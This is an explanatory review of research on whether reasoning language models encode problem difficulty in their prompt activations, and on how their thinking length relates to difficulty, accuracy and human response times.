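# Internal difficulty estimates and thinking length in reasoning models

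## What does it mean for a reasoning model to estimate difficulty before it thinks?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, called the chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek-AI followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download. A model's thinking length is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its chain of thought, and it varies widely with the question. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the model tends to use fewer than 100 tokens on "1+1=?" and more than 18,000 on the hardest problems from a set of 2024 mathematics competitions.

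Questions don't come with difficulty labels, so something in the model must produce the difference in thinking length between an easy problem and a hard one. The difference may arise as the model works, because it keeps writing until it has found and checked an answer, and a hard problem takes more writing. But the model's internal state may also differ between the two problems after it has read the question and before it has written anything. Several research groups, mostly since 2025, have looked for such an advance estimate of difficulty.

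In a minimal sense, a model estimates difficulty if some quantity inside it rises as problems get harder. In a more demanding sense, that quantity also helps to set how long the model thinks. Neither sense requires the model to be able to report its estimate. Language models do badly when a prompt asks them directly how hard a problem is (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*), but this doesn't settle what their internal state contains.

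### Where an advance estimate would sit

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer updates a vector for every token, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. These vectors are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, samples the next token with probabilities based on those scores, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

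The chain of thought sits between a start-of-thinking token and an end-of-thinking token. When DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero, the precursor of R1, it rewarded correct final answers and output that kept the working between these tokens. Neither reward depended on length. The model stops thinking when it produces the end-of-thinking token or reaches a limit set by the user.

A model's thinking length need not exist anywhere as a number before thinking starts. If the end-of-thinking token had a fixed one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing at every step, chains of thought would average 1,000 tokens without any plan. At one in ten thousand, they would average 10,000. Anything that changes this chance changes the expected length, whether it acts while the model reads the question or halfway through the working.

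The last position of the prompt is the natural place to look for an advance estimate. In these models, the activations at a position depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the vector at the last prompt token can reflect the whole problem, while a vector from the middle of the question cannot reflect how it ends. The model also computes its first thinking token from the vector at the last prompt token.

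That last token is usually not part of the question. Software wraps each message in a chat template, a fixed frame of special tokens, and *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) shows how the template ends in several model families. Qwen2.5's template ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. DeepSeek-R1's template adds a start-of-thinking token after that marker, so the token is part of the prompt. The closing tokens are identical for every problem, so any difference between two problems at those positions must come from the text before them. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, read the vector at the start-of-thinking token. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues try each of the last few tokens and keep the one that predicts best on a validation set.

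The vectors at these last tokens are the prompt activations. Later tokens can also draw on the activations at every earlier position, so a failure to find difficulty at the last token would not prove that the model has no access to it. Reading activations requires the model's weights, so most of this work uses open models from 2024 and 2025, many of them small "distilled" models that DeepSeek-AI trained to imitate R1's output.

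### Probes, directions and steering

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to read some quantity from activations. The linear kind multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $w$ the weights, $b$ the constant and $\hat{y}$ the prediction. In a toy model whose activation vectors have only two numbers, a probe for thinking length might have $w = (300, -100)$ and $b = 500$. The probe predicts $600 - 100 + 500 = 1{,}000$ tokens for a problem with $h = (2, 1)$ and 1,900 tokens for one with $h = (5, 1)$.

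To find $w$ and $b$, researchers run many problems through the model, store the vector for each, and pick the values that bring the predictions closest to the known answers. Lugoloobi and Russell sampled 500 problems from each dataset, and a probe with thousands of weights can match 500 training labels exactly, including their noise. To guard against this, researchers usually penalize large weights and test the probe on problems not used for fitting. Sheng and colleagues trained on nine tenths of MATH, a collection of competition problems in five difficulty levels, and tested on the rest. Researchers keep the probe linear because a big enough network on top of the activations might compute the difficulty itself, and we would then learn little about the underlying model from its success.

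A probe's accuracy can be measured by correlation or by $R^2$. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely a plot of predictions against true values follows a straight line (rank correlation does the same for their orderings). $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, with 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average. A probe can have a high correlation and a very low $R^2$. For example, if three problems take 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens and a probe predicts 100, 200 and 300, the correlation is 1 and $R^2$ is about −4.7.

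There is a simpler way to get at difficulty, which involves no fitting. Collect activations for a group of hard problems and a group of easy ones, average each group, and subtract:

$$r = \text{mean}(h_{\text{hard}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{easy}})$$

If activations average $(2, 2)$ on easy problems and $(5, 3)$ on hard ones, the difference in means is $r = (3, 1)$. This vector is a difficulty direction, along which activations shift as problems get harder. Sheng and colleagues computed four such vectors, from level 1 of MATH to each of levels 2 to 5, and averaged them. But the subtraction captures every average difference between the groups. If the hard questions are also longer or contain more geometry, $r$ includes length and geometry too.

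A direction also lets researchers intervene. Steering means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \lambda r$$

With $h = (2, 2)$, $r = (3, 1)$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the steered vector is $(3.5, 2.5)$, halfway from the easy average to the hard one. With $\lambda = -0.5$ it is $(0.5, 1.5)$, which is "easier" than the average easy problem. Researchers then measure how steering changes thinking length and accuracy. They also have to choose which layer to steer. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), which applies the method to behaviours within the chain of thought, chooses by removing the vector at each layer in turn and measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities change.

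### What "difficulty" refers to

All of this presupposes a number for how hard each problem is, and there are several candidates.

Human-rated difficulty comes from how often people solve a problem. One much-used dataset has about 4,000 problems from the AMC, an American competition for secondary school students, with scores that its makers fitted to the students' results. The fitting relies on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each solver $j$ has an ability $\theta_j$, each problem $i$ has a difficulty $b_i$ (a different $b$ from the probe's constant), and the chance of success depends only on the difference:

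$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

A solver of ability 1 has a 50% chance on a problem of difficulty 1, about 88% at difficulty −1 and about 12% at difficulty 3. A computer estimates abilities and difficulties from a table of who solved what by searching for the values that make the table most probable. Unlike a plain success rate, this method does not make a problem look easy just because only strong solvers attempted it.

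The Rasch model assumes that the chance of success always falls as $b_i$ rises, so problems rank from easy to hard in the same order for every solver. It therefore can't represent a problem that one solver finds hard and another, equally able overall, finds easy. Such cases are common with language models, partly because a model may have seen a famous problem many times in training.

Model-specific difficulty avoids the assumption by measuring how often the model in question solves the problem. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues had each model answer every question repeatedly and used the share of correct answers as the estimate. This estimate is noisy. They used 50 runs for small models and 5 for the larger GPT-OSS-20B. For a problem that the model solves half the time, the typical error is about 7 percentage points with 50 runs and about 22 with 5. They found that human-rated and model-specific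 difficulty are distinct signals in the activations.

Some datasets have difficulty scores based on the success rates of a pool of language models. These scores don't measure how hard a problem is for people or for the particular model under study.

Structural difficulty ignores solvers and counts something in the problem, such as the number of steps in a calculation or the number of conditions in a logic puzzle that asks whether they can all hold at once. These measures agree only loosely with difficulty in practice. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, fitted a Rasch scale to repeated runs of 32 models and compared it with the labels that came with the problems. The rank correlation was 0.56 with the number of conditions in logic puzzles, 0.55 with the ratings of competitive programming problems and 0.42 with the five levels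 of MATH. The MATH result is a reason for caution about the difficulty direction of Sheng and colleagues, which relies on those levels as labels.

The last candidate is the least thinking the model needs to answer correctly. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut a finished chain of thought after each step, force the model to answer from what is left, and take the length of the shortest piece that yields the correct answer as the problem's difficulty for that model. If a chain has 40 steps and the forced answer is first correct after step 6, the difficulty is 6. Of the candidates, this measure is closest to what a good advance estimate would have to predict. However, a forced answer may be right by luck, and the measure depends on a single chain, when another attempt might have reached the answer sooner. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning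 Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reduces the effect of luck by sampling several answers at each cut and looking for the earliest point where the share of correct answers peaks.

Overthinking is thinking longer than a correct answer needs, without improving accuracy or while reducing it. Caldarella and colleagues call it verbose if the final answer is still right and harmful if the model reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Steps 7 to 40 in the example above are one of these two kinds of overthinking. Underthinking is stopping, or dropping a promising line of reasoning, before doing the thinking a correct answer needs. Wrong advance estimates could cause both, but so could other failures. For example, a model with a perfect estimate might still fail to detect that it has finished.

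### Encoded, used, accurate

The idea that a model estimates difficulty before it thinks involves three claims, which need different evidence. The first is that the model has an internal estimate of difficulty before it starts thinking, the second is that this estimate is accurate, and the third is that it affects how long the model thinks. A model could encode difficulty in its prompt activations but not use it, stopping whenever it reaches an answer. Or its thinking length could follow an internal estimate that is badly wrong.

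To show that a model encodes difficulty, a probe must predict difficulty on new problems. It must also do better than a prediction based on the wording alone, because a question's text reveals a good deal about its difficulty. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues therefore train two predictors for comparison, one that uses only the number of words in the question and one that uses which words occur and how distinctive they are. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a probe trained on olympiad-style problems assigns lower difficulty to elementary school arithmetic. This supports the claim, but the probe might be responding to short, schoolbook wording, so separating problems of similar style is stronger evidence.

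Even an excellent probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can carry "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never touches. Harding draws a similar distinction in philosophy. Under Harding's 2023 criteria, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, a system represents a property only if it uses the information for the task at hand.

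Showing that the model uses the difficulty signal to set thinking length requires an intervention, and the obvious one is steering. Pushing activations towards "hard" should lengthen the chain of thought and pushing them towards "easy" should shorten it, by amounts that grow with the steering strength $\lambda$. An equally large push in an unrelated direction should not have the same effect. This control matters because when *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) steered Qwen3-4B and a GLM model along a direction for whether to call a tool, the chain of thought grew significantly longer in most cases.

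Where the vector is added also matters. Sheng and colleagues add theirs at every layer and every position, so it keeps acting throughout the chain of thought. A resulting change in length shows that the direction can influence when the model stops, but not that its value at the end of the prompt normally does. Testing that would require steering only the prompt tokens. A better test would be to erase the differences between easy and hard prompts along that direction. If the model still wrote more on the hard prompts, it would not need the signal to do so.

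If a probe trained on human difficulty ratings predicts them well, the model's activations contain information about those ratings. That doesn't establish that the model accurately estimates how much thinking it needs. A test of accuracy should start from the quantity that actually affects thinking length, if there is one, and check whether it tracks the least thinking that suffices, or at least the model's own success rate. The most informative problems are those whose difficulty for people differs from their difficulty for the model, such as a notorious competition problem that the model solves every time in a few lines, or a simple-looking question that it usually gets wrong.

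## Do reasoning models think longer on harder problems?

On average, reasoning models think longer on harder problems, and the problems they think longest about also tend to take people longest. The best-known evidence is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* by de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), who gave people and models the same problems from seven tasks: arithmetic written in digits, arithmetic written in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive judgements about short scenarios, and puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another and applies it to a new grid.

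The researchers measured response time for people but counted tokens for models, because a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on the model (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*, 2025). The main analysis used DeepSeek-R1, and other open reasoning models of the time gave similar results. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the correlation between thinking length and average human response time within a task ranged from 0.34 to 0.89. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the mean of these correlations as 0.57. It also reports a correlation of 0.97 between each task's average thinking length and its average response time. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, while ARC took the most of both.

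The 0.97 correlation is less impressive than the within-task one because it rests on seven points, and almost any sensible measure of workload would rank a short sum below a grid puzzle. The within-task correlation of 0.57 compares problems that are much more alike. At that level, thinking length and human response time share about a third of their variation, which leaves most of the differences between similar problems unexplained.

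### Three objections

Three critical letters appeared in the same journal, PNAS, in 2026, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each. Hu and Wang summarize the exchange. Marin Dujmović compared birds with cars to argue that two systems can have correlated behaviour without sharing a mechanism. De Varda and colleagues replied that their claim concerned how effort is spread over problems, not the algorithm behind it. That seems right to me for the present question, since Dujmović grants that thinking length and the time people take rise together.

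Yueqing Hu, the first author of the Hu and Wang paper, argued in a second letter that the tokens might be scaffolding, text that helps the model produce its next tokens without recording the computation behind the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a chain of thought need not be a faithful record for its length to follow difficulty. Hu's argument also does not refute the correlation.

The letter by Ivan Vankov and colleagues raises a stronger objection. When they varied the reasoning effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model OpenAI released in 2025, accuracy barely changed in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long chains of thought for trivial questions such as "2 + 2 = ?". They concluded that thinking length may reflect verbosity learned in training. Such a model could still write more on hard problems because similar problems had long solutions in its training data.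 De Varda and colleagues replied that thinking length is linked to accuracy and follows several known sources of difficulty in arithmetic.

Hu and Wang then ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on all seven tasks except ARC. The within-task correlations with human time ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 and barely changed with the effort setting. They interpret this stability as a sign that training fixes how the model distributes its thinking. But the setting also barely changed thinking length. On arithmetic, the models wrote about as many tokens at high effort as at low. Hu and Wang note that an unchanged correlation is uninformative if the setting fails to change thinking length, and their statistical tests for an effect of the setting were inconclusive.

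Their arithmetic comparisons are more useful. They compared subtraction with addition, sums with and without a carry, three numbers with two, and two-digit numbers with one-digit numbers. The harder version produced the longer chain of thought in 47 of 48 comparisons. The three effort settings gave nearly the same token counts on arithmetic, so the 48 comparisons amount to little more than 16, but the pattern is still consistent. Some of these contrasts could reflect question length, since three numbers make a longer question than two. The carry contrast can't, because "12 + 15" and "17 + 15" are equally long. People took reliably longer over carries when the sum was in digits but not when it was in words. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote significantly more on carries in digits, but GPT-OSS-20B did not. A general habit of verbosity would not easily explain the larger model's result.

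Most activation studies use distilled models, whose thinking length may match human difficulty less closely. Hu and Wang cite earlier work in which Hu and others compared reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning with models distilled from them. The average correlation between chain-of-thought length and human response time was 0.64 for the models trained by reinforcement learning and 0.34 for the distilled models, though the distilled models still wrote long chains of thought.

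### Setting the difficulty in advance

All of these studies except the arithmetic comparisons measure difficulty by how long people took. Davidson instead fixed the difficulty before anyone saw the problems. Each of 1,854 people in the United States saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and picked the post in each pair that was more likely to break a hate speech policy. The slur in each post varied at random. If one post contains a racist slur and the other has none, the choice is easy. If both contain the same slur, the reader has to weigh the topic, the author and the replies.

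Six reasoning models judged the same pairs of posts: three closed models from 2025 (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) and three smaller open models from 2025 and 2026. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer, and the models' chains of thought were between 51% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 306% (Qwen 3.5 9B) longer.

Because the slurs were random, the change in the posts caused the longer thinking. The posts were similar in length and had no correct answer for a model to have memorized. However, a repeated slur is plainly visible in the text, so a model could respond to the repetition without estimating difficulty. "Difficulty" here also means a close decision rather than a long calculation. On other kinds of problems, such as mazes, thinking length does not always increase with difficulty.

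In Davidson's data, the correlation between human response time and thinking length depended heavily on which decisions were averaged together. It was 0.15 to 0.19 for single decisions and 0.85 to 0.93 when Davidson averaged the decisions within each of the 28 possible combinations of slurs. Averaging over random groups of the same size left it at 0.14 to 0.19, so the rise came from grouping similar problems together. The correlation for single decisions is weak partly because people differ in how fast they read and how much attention they pay, which adds noise to the human times. Thinking length is therefore a good guide to which kinds of problem people find hard, but not to how long one person will take on a given problem.

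None of this evidence shows whether models estimate difficulty in advance or simply write until they have an answer, because either would produce longer chains on harder problems.

### Many problems, or many attempts at one problem

The comparisons so far have been between different problems. Comparing several attempts at the same problem can give the opposite result, as in this invented example, where a model tries each of three problems four times.

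| Problem | Correct attempts | Tokens in correct attempts | Tokens in wrong attempts | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 of 4 | 400, 500, 600 | 900 | 600 |
| Medium | 2 of 4 | 1,600, 2,000 | 2,800, 3,600 | 2,500 |
| Hard | 1 of 4 | 5,000 | 7,000, 8,000, 9,000 | 7,250 |

Average thinking length rises with difficulty, from 600 to 7,250 tokens, but within each row the correct attempts are the shorter ones. Hard problems do need long thinking, even though the only correct attempt at the hard problem was also the shortest.

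Pooling all twelve attempts exaggerates the second pattern. The six wrong attempts average about 5,200 tokens, about three times the 1,700 or so for the six correct ones. Within each problem, wrong attempts are only 1.6 to 1.8 times as long as correct ones. The pooled ratio is larger because the hard problem, where every attempt is long, accounts for three of the six wrong attempts but only one of the six correct ones.

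Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it*, found this double pattern in real models. They ran four open reasoning models 20 times on each of 90 competition mathematics problems and 198 multiple-choice science questions, then compared the accuracy of the shortest, the longest and a randomly chosen attempt at each question. The table gives average accuracy on the mathematics problems, with mean thinking length in brackets.

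| Model | Shortest attempt | Random attempt | Longest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% (7,083) | 47.7% (12,270) | 28.9% (19,098) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% (5,791) | 55.5% (11,218) | 37.8% (19,233) |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% (10,109) | 68.9% (14,685) | 56.7% (21,867) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3% (12,750) | 78.2% (18,954) | 58.9% (24,615) |

For every model, picking the longest attempt instead of a random one lowers accuracy by more than picking the shortest raises it. The longest attempt did worse than a random one on every benchmark, while the shortest did slightly worse on some. The evidence is therefore strongest that unusually long attempts tend to fail. Hassid and colleagues excluded attempts that didn't finish thinking within 32,768 tokens, many of which were stuck in loops, so the full gap is probably larger.

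Across the three mathematics competitions in the same data, all four models thought longest on the one where they were least accurate and for the shortest time on the one where they were most accurate. The science questions do not fit this pattern. DeepSeek-R1-0528 averaged 11,843 tokens on them and got 76.2% right, compared with 16,862 tokens and 83.8% on the 2024 mathematics problems. A model does not always think for long about questions it often gets wrong, especially when the answer depends on knowledge that more reasoning may not supply.

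The table does not prove that cutting an attempt short makes it more accurate. An attempt that starts with the right idea may finish early and be correct, while one that starts badly keeps searching and often fails. The bad start would then cause both the length and the error. The table would look the same if overthinking caused the errors.

Hassid and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on the shortest of several chains of thought for each problem, on the longest, or on a random one. Training on the shortest chains led to shorter thinking and better accuracy, while training on the longest led to longer thinking with no significant gain in accuracy. This suggests that some of the extra length is useless, although the shorter chains may also have been better examples in other ways.

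Any difficulty estimate in a model's prompt activations is the same for every attempt at a question, so it could at best predict the question's typical thinking length. The longest of DeepSeek-R1-0528's 20 attempts at a question was on average about twice as long as the shortest. Random sampling after the prompt produces this difference, as well as the link between length and error among attempts at the same question.

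### Failed attempts by people and models

People show a different pattern within a problem. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) reanalysed the public data of de Varda and colleagues, with six open reasoning models and DeepSeek-V3, which does not think before answering. The main test used H-ARC, a record of 4,091 human attempts at 400 ARC puzzles. Across puzzles, the rank correlation with human time was 0.16 to 0.30 for thinking length in the five reasoning models with enough data, and −0.05 for DeepSeek-V3's output length. The reasoning models therefore show a weak version of the original finding, while DeepSeek-V3 does not show it.

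To compare attempts at the same puzzle, Wang fitted a regression of this form:

$$\log t = \gamma_{\text{puzzle}} + \delta_{\text{solver}} + \beta c + \beta_M c M + \varepsilon$$

Here $t$ is human time or thinking length, $c$ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and $M$ is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The constant $\gamma$ accounts for how long a puzzle takes in general, $\delta$ accounts for how long a solver usually takes, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. The gap between correct and wrong attempts is $\beta$ for people and $\beta + \beta_M$ for models.

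Wang estimates $\beta_M$ at −0.66, with a 95% interval from −0.81 to −0.50. Since $\beta_M$ is on a log scale, the ratio of correct to wrong length is about half as large for models as for people. When Wang fitted the two groups separately, people's correct attempts took about 27% longer than their wrong attempts at the same puzzle, while the models' wrong attempts were about 31% longer than their correct ones.

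On the same puzzle, people take longer on correct attempts than on wrong ones. This doesn't appear in the raw averages because people are also faster and more successful on easy puzzles, which raises the average time of wrong attempts relative to correct ones. The two effects nearly cancel, so the average human time is nearly the same for right and wrong attempts.

Wang attributes the human pattern to people often giving up. Among wrong human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the answer grid and the slowest quarter had 79, so some people stopped early and others worked hard and still failed. However, the data do not identify the participants. If careful people take longer and succeed more often, the same pattern would appear even if nobody gave up.

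The result for models has a more serious limit. Each model tried each puzzle once, so the comparison within a puzzle is between different models, whereas Hassid and colleagues compared 20 attempts by the same model. If a puzzle is hard for DeepSeek-R1 and easy for GPT-OSS-120B, R1 will probably write more and fail more often, as we would expect if thinking length followed model-specific difficulty. The regression removes the difficulty that all solvers share, but not the difficulty specific to each model. Also, only 247 of the 1,637 model attempts that Wang could score were correct, and only 20 of those came from QwQ-32B.

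The other two tasks give the result weaker support. On INTUIT, which tests intuitive reasoning, the estimates are in the same direction, although the human effect alone is not statistically significant. On Cortes, a relational reasoning task, correct attempts were longer for both people and models in separate fits, but shorter for models when Wang fitted the two groups together. Each model made only five to eight errors on Cortes, too few to tell which fit is right.

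Even so, it is plausible that people and models differ in when they stop. Wang frames the decision as a comparison between the expected benefit of one more step and its cost:

$$\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \mid s_t] - \kappa$$

$V(s_t)$ is the value of stopping now with the best answer available, and $\kappa$ is the penalty for taking another step. Continuing makes sense while the result is positive. For a person, each step takes time and effort, so $\kappa$ is substantial, and a puzzle that seems hopeless is not worth much more work. R1-Zero's training rewards did not penalize extra tokens. A model trained that way would have reason to continue for as long as it had any chance of improving its answer, and its longest attempts would often be the hopeless ones.

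This explanation doesn't easily account for DeepSeek-V3, which also wrote more when it was wrong on Cortes, even though it wasn't trained to think at length before answering. Wang proposes measuring the benefit of further thinking directly by giving the same model random token budgets on the same problem many times. If accuracy keeps rising with the budget, long failures are a side effect of a policy that helps on average. If accuracy levels off while the chains keep growing, the model is thinking past the point where it helps.

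## Can a problem's difficulty be read from activations at the prompt?

Thinking length can't settle whether models estimate difficulty in advance, so the evidence has to come from activations. In the largest search for such estimates, Lugoloobi and Russell trained linear probes on 60 open models from 2024 and 2025, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The difficulty scores were based on students' results for AMC competition problems, contestants' results for problems from the programming contest website Codeforces, and the results of a pool of language models for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems.

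They sampled 500 problems from each set and stored the activation vector at every layer for each token between the end of the question and the start of the answer. They fitted a separate probe for every combination of layer and token and scored it by five-fold cross-validation, which trains the probe on four fifths of the problems, tests it on the rest, and repeats until every problem has been tested once. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and listed difficulty, averaged over the five rounds. The best probe reached 0.88 on AMC, 0.81 on Codeforces and 0.58 on GSM8K.

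Each of these is the highest score among many probes per model, and picking the best probe after seeing the scores inflates the result. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues avoided this bias in a 2026 follow-up on AMC. They trained on 640 problems, chose the layer and token on another 160, and tested once on 2,975 new ones. The correlations were between 0.83 and 0.87 for two Qwen2.5-Math models and GPT-OSS-20B, so the earlier result holds up. However, the words in the question alone gave 0.72 to 0.74, and the number of words gave 0.15. The activations add some information beyond the wording, but much less than 0.88 alone suggests.

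Lugoloobi and Russell also asked whether larger models give better probes. They fitted a power law to the distance between the best correlation $\rho$ and a perfect score, where $N$ is the number of parameters:

$$1 - \rho = C N^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.045 on AMC, which means that a model ten times larger closes about 10% of the remaining distance to 1. For example, a model at 0.84 would move to about 0.86. The same increase in size closes about 14% of the distance on Codeforces and under 5% on GSM8K. These gains are small compared with what tiny models already achieve. Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 0.6 billion parameters and was not trained to follow instructions, reached 0.84 on AMC.

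### Difficulty for people and difficulty for the model

Lugoloobi and Russell interpret the gap between AMC and GSM8K as a sign that models encode how hard problems are for people but struggle to encode how hard they are for other language models. Their design can't establish this, because the two datasets differ in both the source of the labels and the type of problem, and either difference could produce the gap. AMC has human labels and competition problems, while GSM8K has model-generated labels and school arithmetic problems, which vary less in difficulty.

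Separating the two requires both kinds of label on the same problems. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues labelled AMC problems with both the students' results and each model's own success rate. The table gives rank correlations on the test problems.

| Label and predictor | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-rated, probe | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
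| Human-rated, words only | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Own success rate, probe | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Own success rate, words only | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The gap remains on identical problems, so the label source itself matters. Noise in the success rates explains little of the gap. If the true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, 50 runs per problem, as used for the Qwen models, would still allow a correlation of about 0.98, and five runs, as used for GPT-OSS-20B, would allow about 0.85.

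As GPT-OSS-20B thinks harder, the score for predicting its success from activations falls from 0.58 to 0.40. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning makes the model's success harder to read from its activations. But the words-only predictor, which doesn't use activations, loses a larger share of its score, falling from 0.42 to 0.25, so its decline must come from the labels. At higher effort the model solves more of the problems, and the remaining failures may depend less on anything visible in the question. This would lower both scores without any change in what the model encodes.

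The activations do contain information specific to the model. At every effort setting, the probe for success predicted which problems GPT-OSS-20B would get wrong (by majority vote over five answers) better than the true human difficulty scores did.

The probe does not always beat a predictor that uses only the problem's wording. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on programming problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81, and the wording-only predictor did at least as well. AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen solved problem above a randomly chosen unsolved one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

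The type of problem matters too. A study with a different method found that the difficulty of GSM8K problems remains hard to read from activations even when the label is the model's own success.

### Learning from every token of the answer

A plain probe learns from one vector per question. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, also use the vectors that follow. They treat an answer as a sequence of states, one for each token, and give a reward only at the end, according to the quality of the answer. A small two-layer network learns the value of each state, which is the reward to expect from there on:

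$$V(s_t) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state after $t$ tokens and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, which shrinks rewards that are further away. The value at the last token is the reward. The state $s_0$ depends only on the question, so $V(s_0)$ serves as the difficulty estimate, and a low value indicates a hard question.

The network learns by temporal differences, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts each estimate towards the next one. Suppose an answer has three states, which the network values at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the answer turns out to be correct (a reward of 1). With $\gamma = 1$, the errors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, so training raises all three estimates a little. Over many answers, the outcomes come to influence the estimate made at the question.

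Unlike a probe on the prompt, the method provides a running estimate at any point in an answer. At the prompt, it estimates the same quantity as a plain probe trained on right and wrong answers, because with $\gamma = 1$ and a reward of 1 for correct answers, $V(s_0)$ is the chance of success. Learning from every token might make the estimate more accurate. Zhu and colleagues compare their method with five others, including asking the model, checking whether repeated answers agree and fine-tuning a model to judge difficulty. They don't compare it with a plain probe on the same labels, so its benefit over one at the prompt is unknown.

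Zhu and colleagues tested two open vision-language models from 2025, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct and InternVL3-8B, neither of which is a reasoning model. They counted a question as easy if the model answered it correctly in all three attempts, and as hard otherwise. For the Qwen model, predicting difficulty from activations gave an AUROC of 0.94 on MMBench and 0.93 on ScienceQA, which both combine images with text. The AUROC was 0.86 on math problems with images, 0.81 and 0.73 on two sets of common-sense questions, and 0.67 on GSM8K. Agreement among ten sampled answers gave 0.66 on GSM8K, so the activations had almost no advantage there.

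One plausible reason for the spread is that the high scores come from collections that mix many kinds of question. A network can do well on such a mixture by learning which kinds the model tends to fail, without judging the individual question. GSM8K has essentially one kind, so if this explanation is right, the AUROC of 0.67 better reflects how well the method can compare similar problems.

The running estimate may also add little early in a chain of thought. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) tested whether signals from inside an unfinished run help to predict success once the problem's difficulty is known. On new problems, at a point fixed in advance, the signals gave no detectable improvement. A later search from 128 to 2,048 tokens found no point at which they worked better. The study also reconstructed an earlier positive result, which fell to chance when attempts were compared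 only with others at the same problem. For the first couple of thousand tokens, a probe on the run may therefore mostly be measuring the problem's difficulty.

### Topic, uncertainty and attention heads

Competition mathematics problems also fall into types, which a probe could rely on. Sunbowen Lee and colleagues examine this in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*. They trained a probe on the final-layer vector at the last prompt token in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its R1-distilled relative and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The problems came from DeepMath, a set of olympiad-style problems whose difficulty people rated from 3 to 9.

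They then used a partial correlation to check how much of the correlation remained after controlling for prompt length, prompt topic, and first-token entropy. First-token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens of its answer, and so how uncertain it is about how to begin. A partial correlation removes from both the probe's prediction and the rated difficulty whatever the controls can predict, then correlates what is left.

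| Model | Probe alone | Probe after all controls | Entropy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.18 |

Lee and colleagues emphasize that the probe keeps a positive correlation in every model, but the size of the drop seems more important. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the correlation almost disappears.

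Entropy can't explain most of this drop, because a single control that correlates at 0.60 with difficulty can't lower a correlation of 0.85 below about 0.75. Prompt length and topic must explain the rest, and topic is the more likely of the two, since length predicted difficulty poorly on AMC. The probe may therefore have learned mostly that some branches of olympiad mathematics have higher ratings than others. That would be a crude difficulty estimate, because it would give every problem in a branch the same rating.

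Another of their tests, which applied the DeepMath probe without retraining to 500 problems from MATH, gave more favourable results. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the rank correlation was 0.47 overall and averaged 0.49 within each of the seven subjects. For Llama it was 0.41 overall and 0.43 within subjects. Here the probe did order problems from the same subject, so it had learned more than how to recognise a problem's broad subject. However, the correlations are about half those on DeepMath, and MATH's five difficulty levels are a rough scale.

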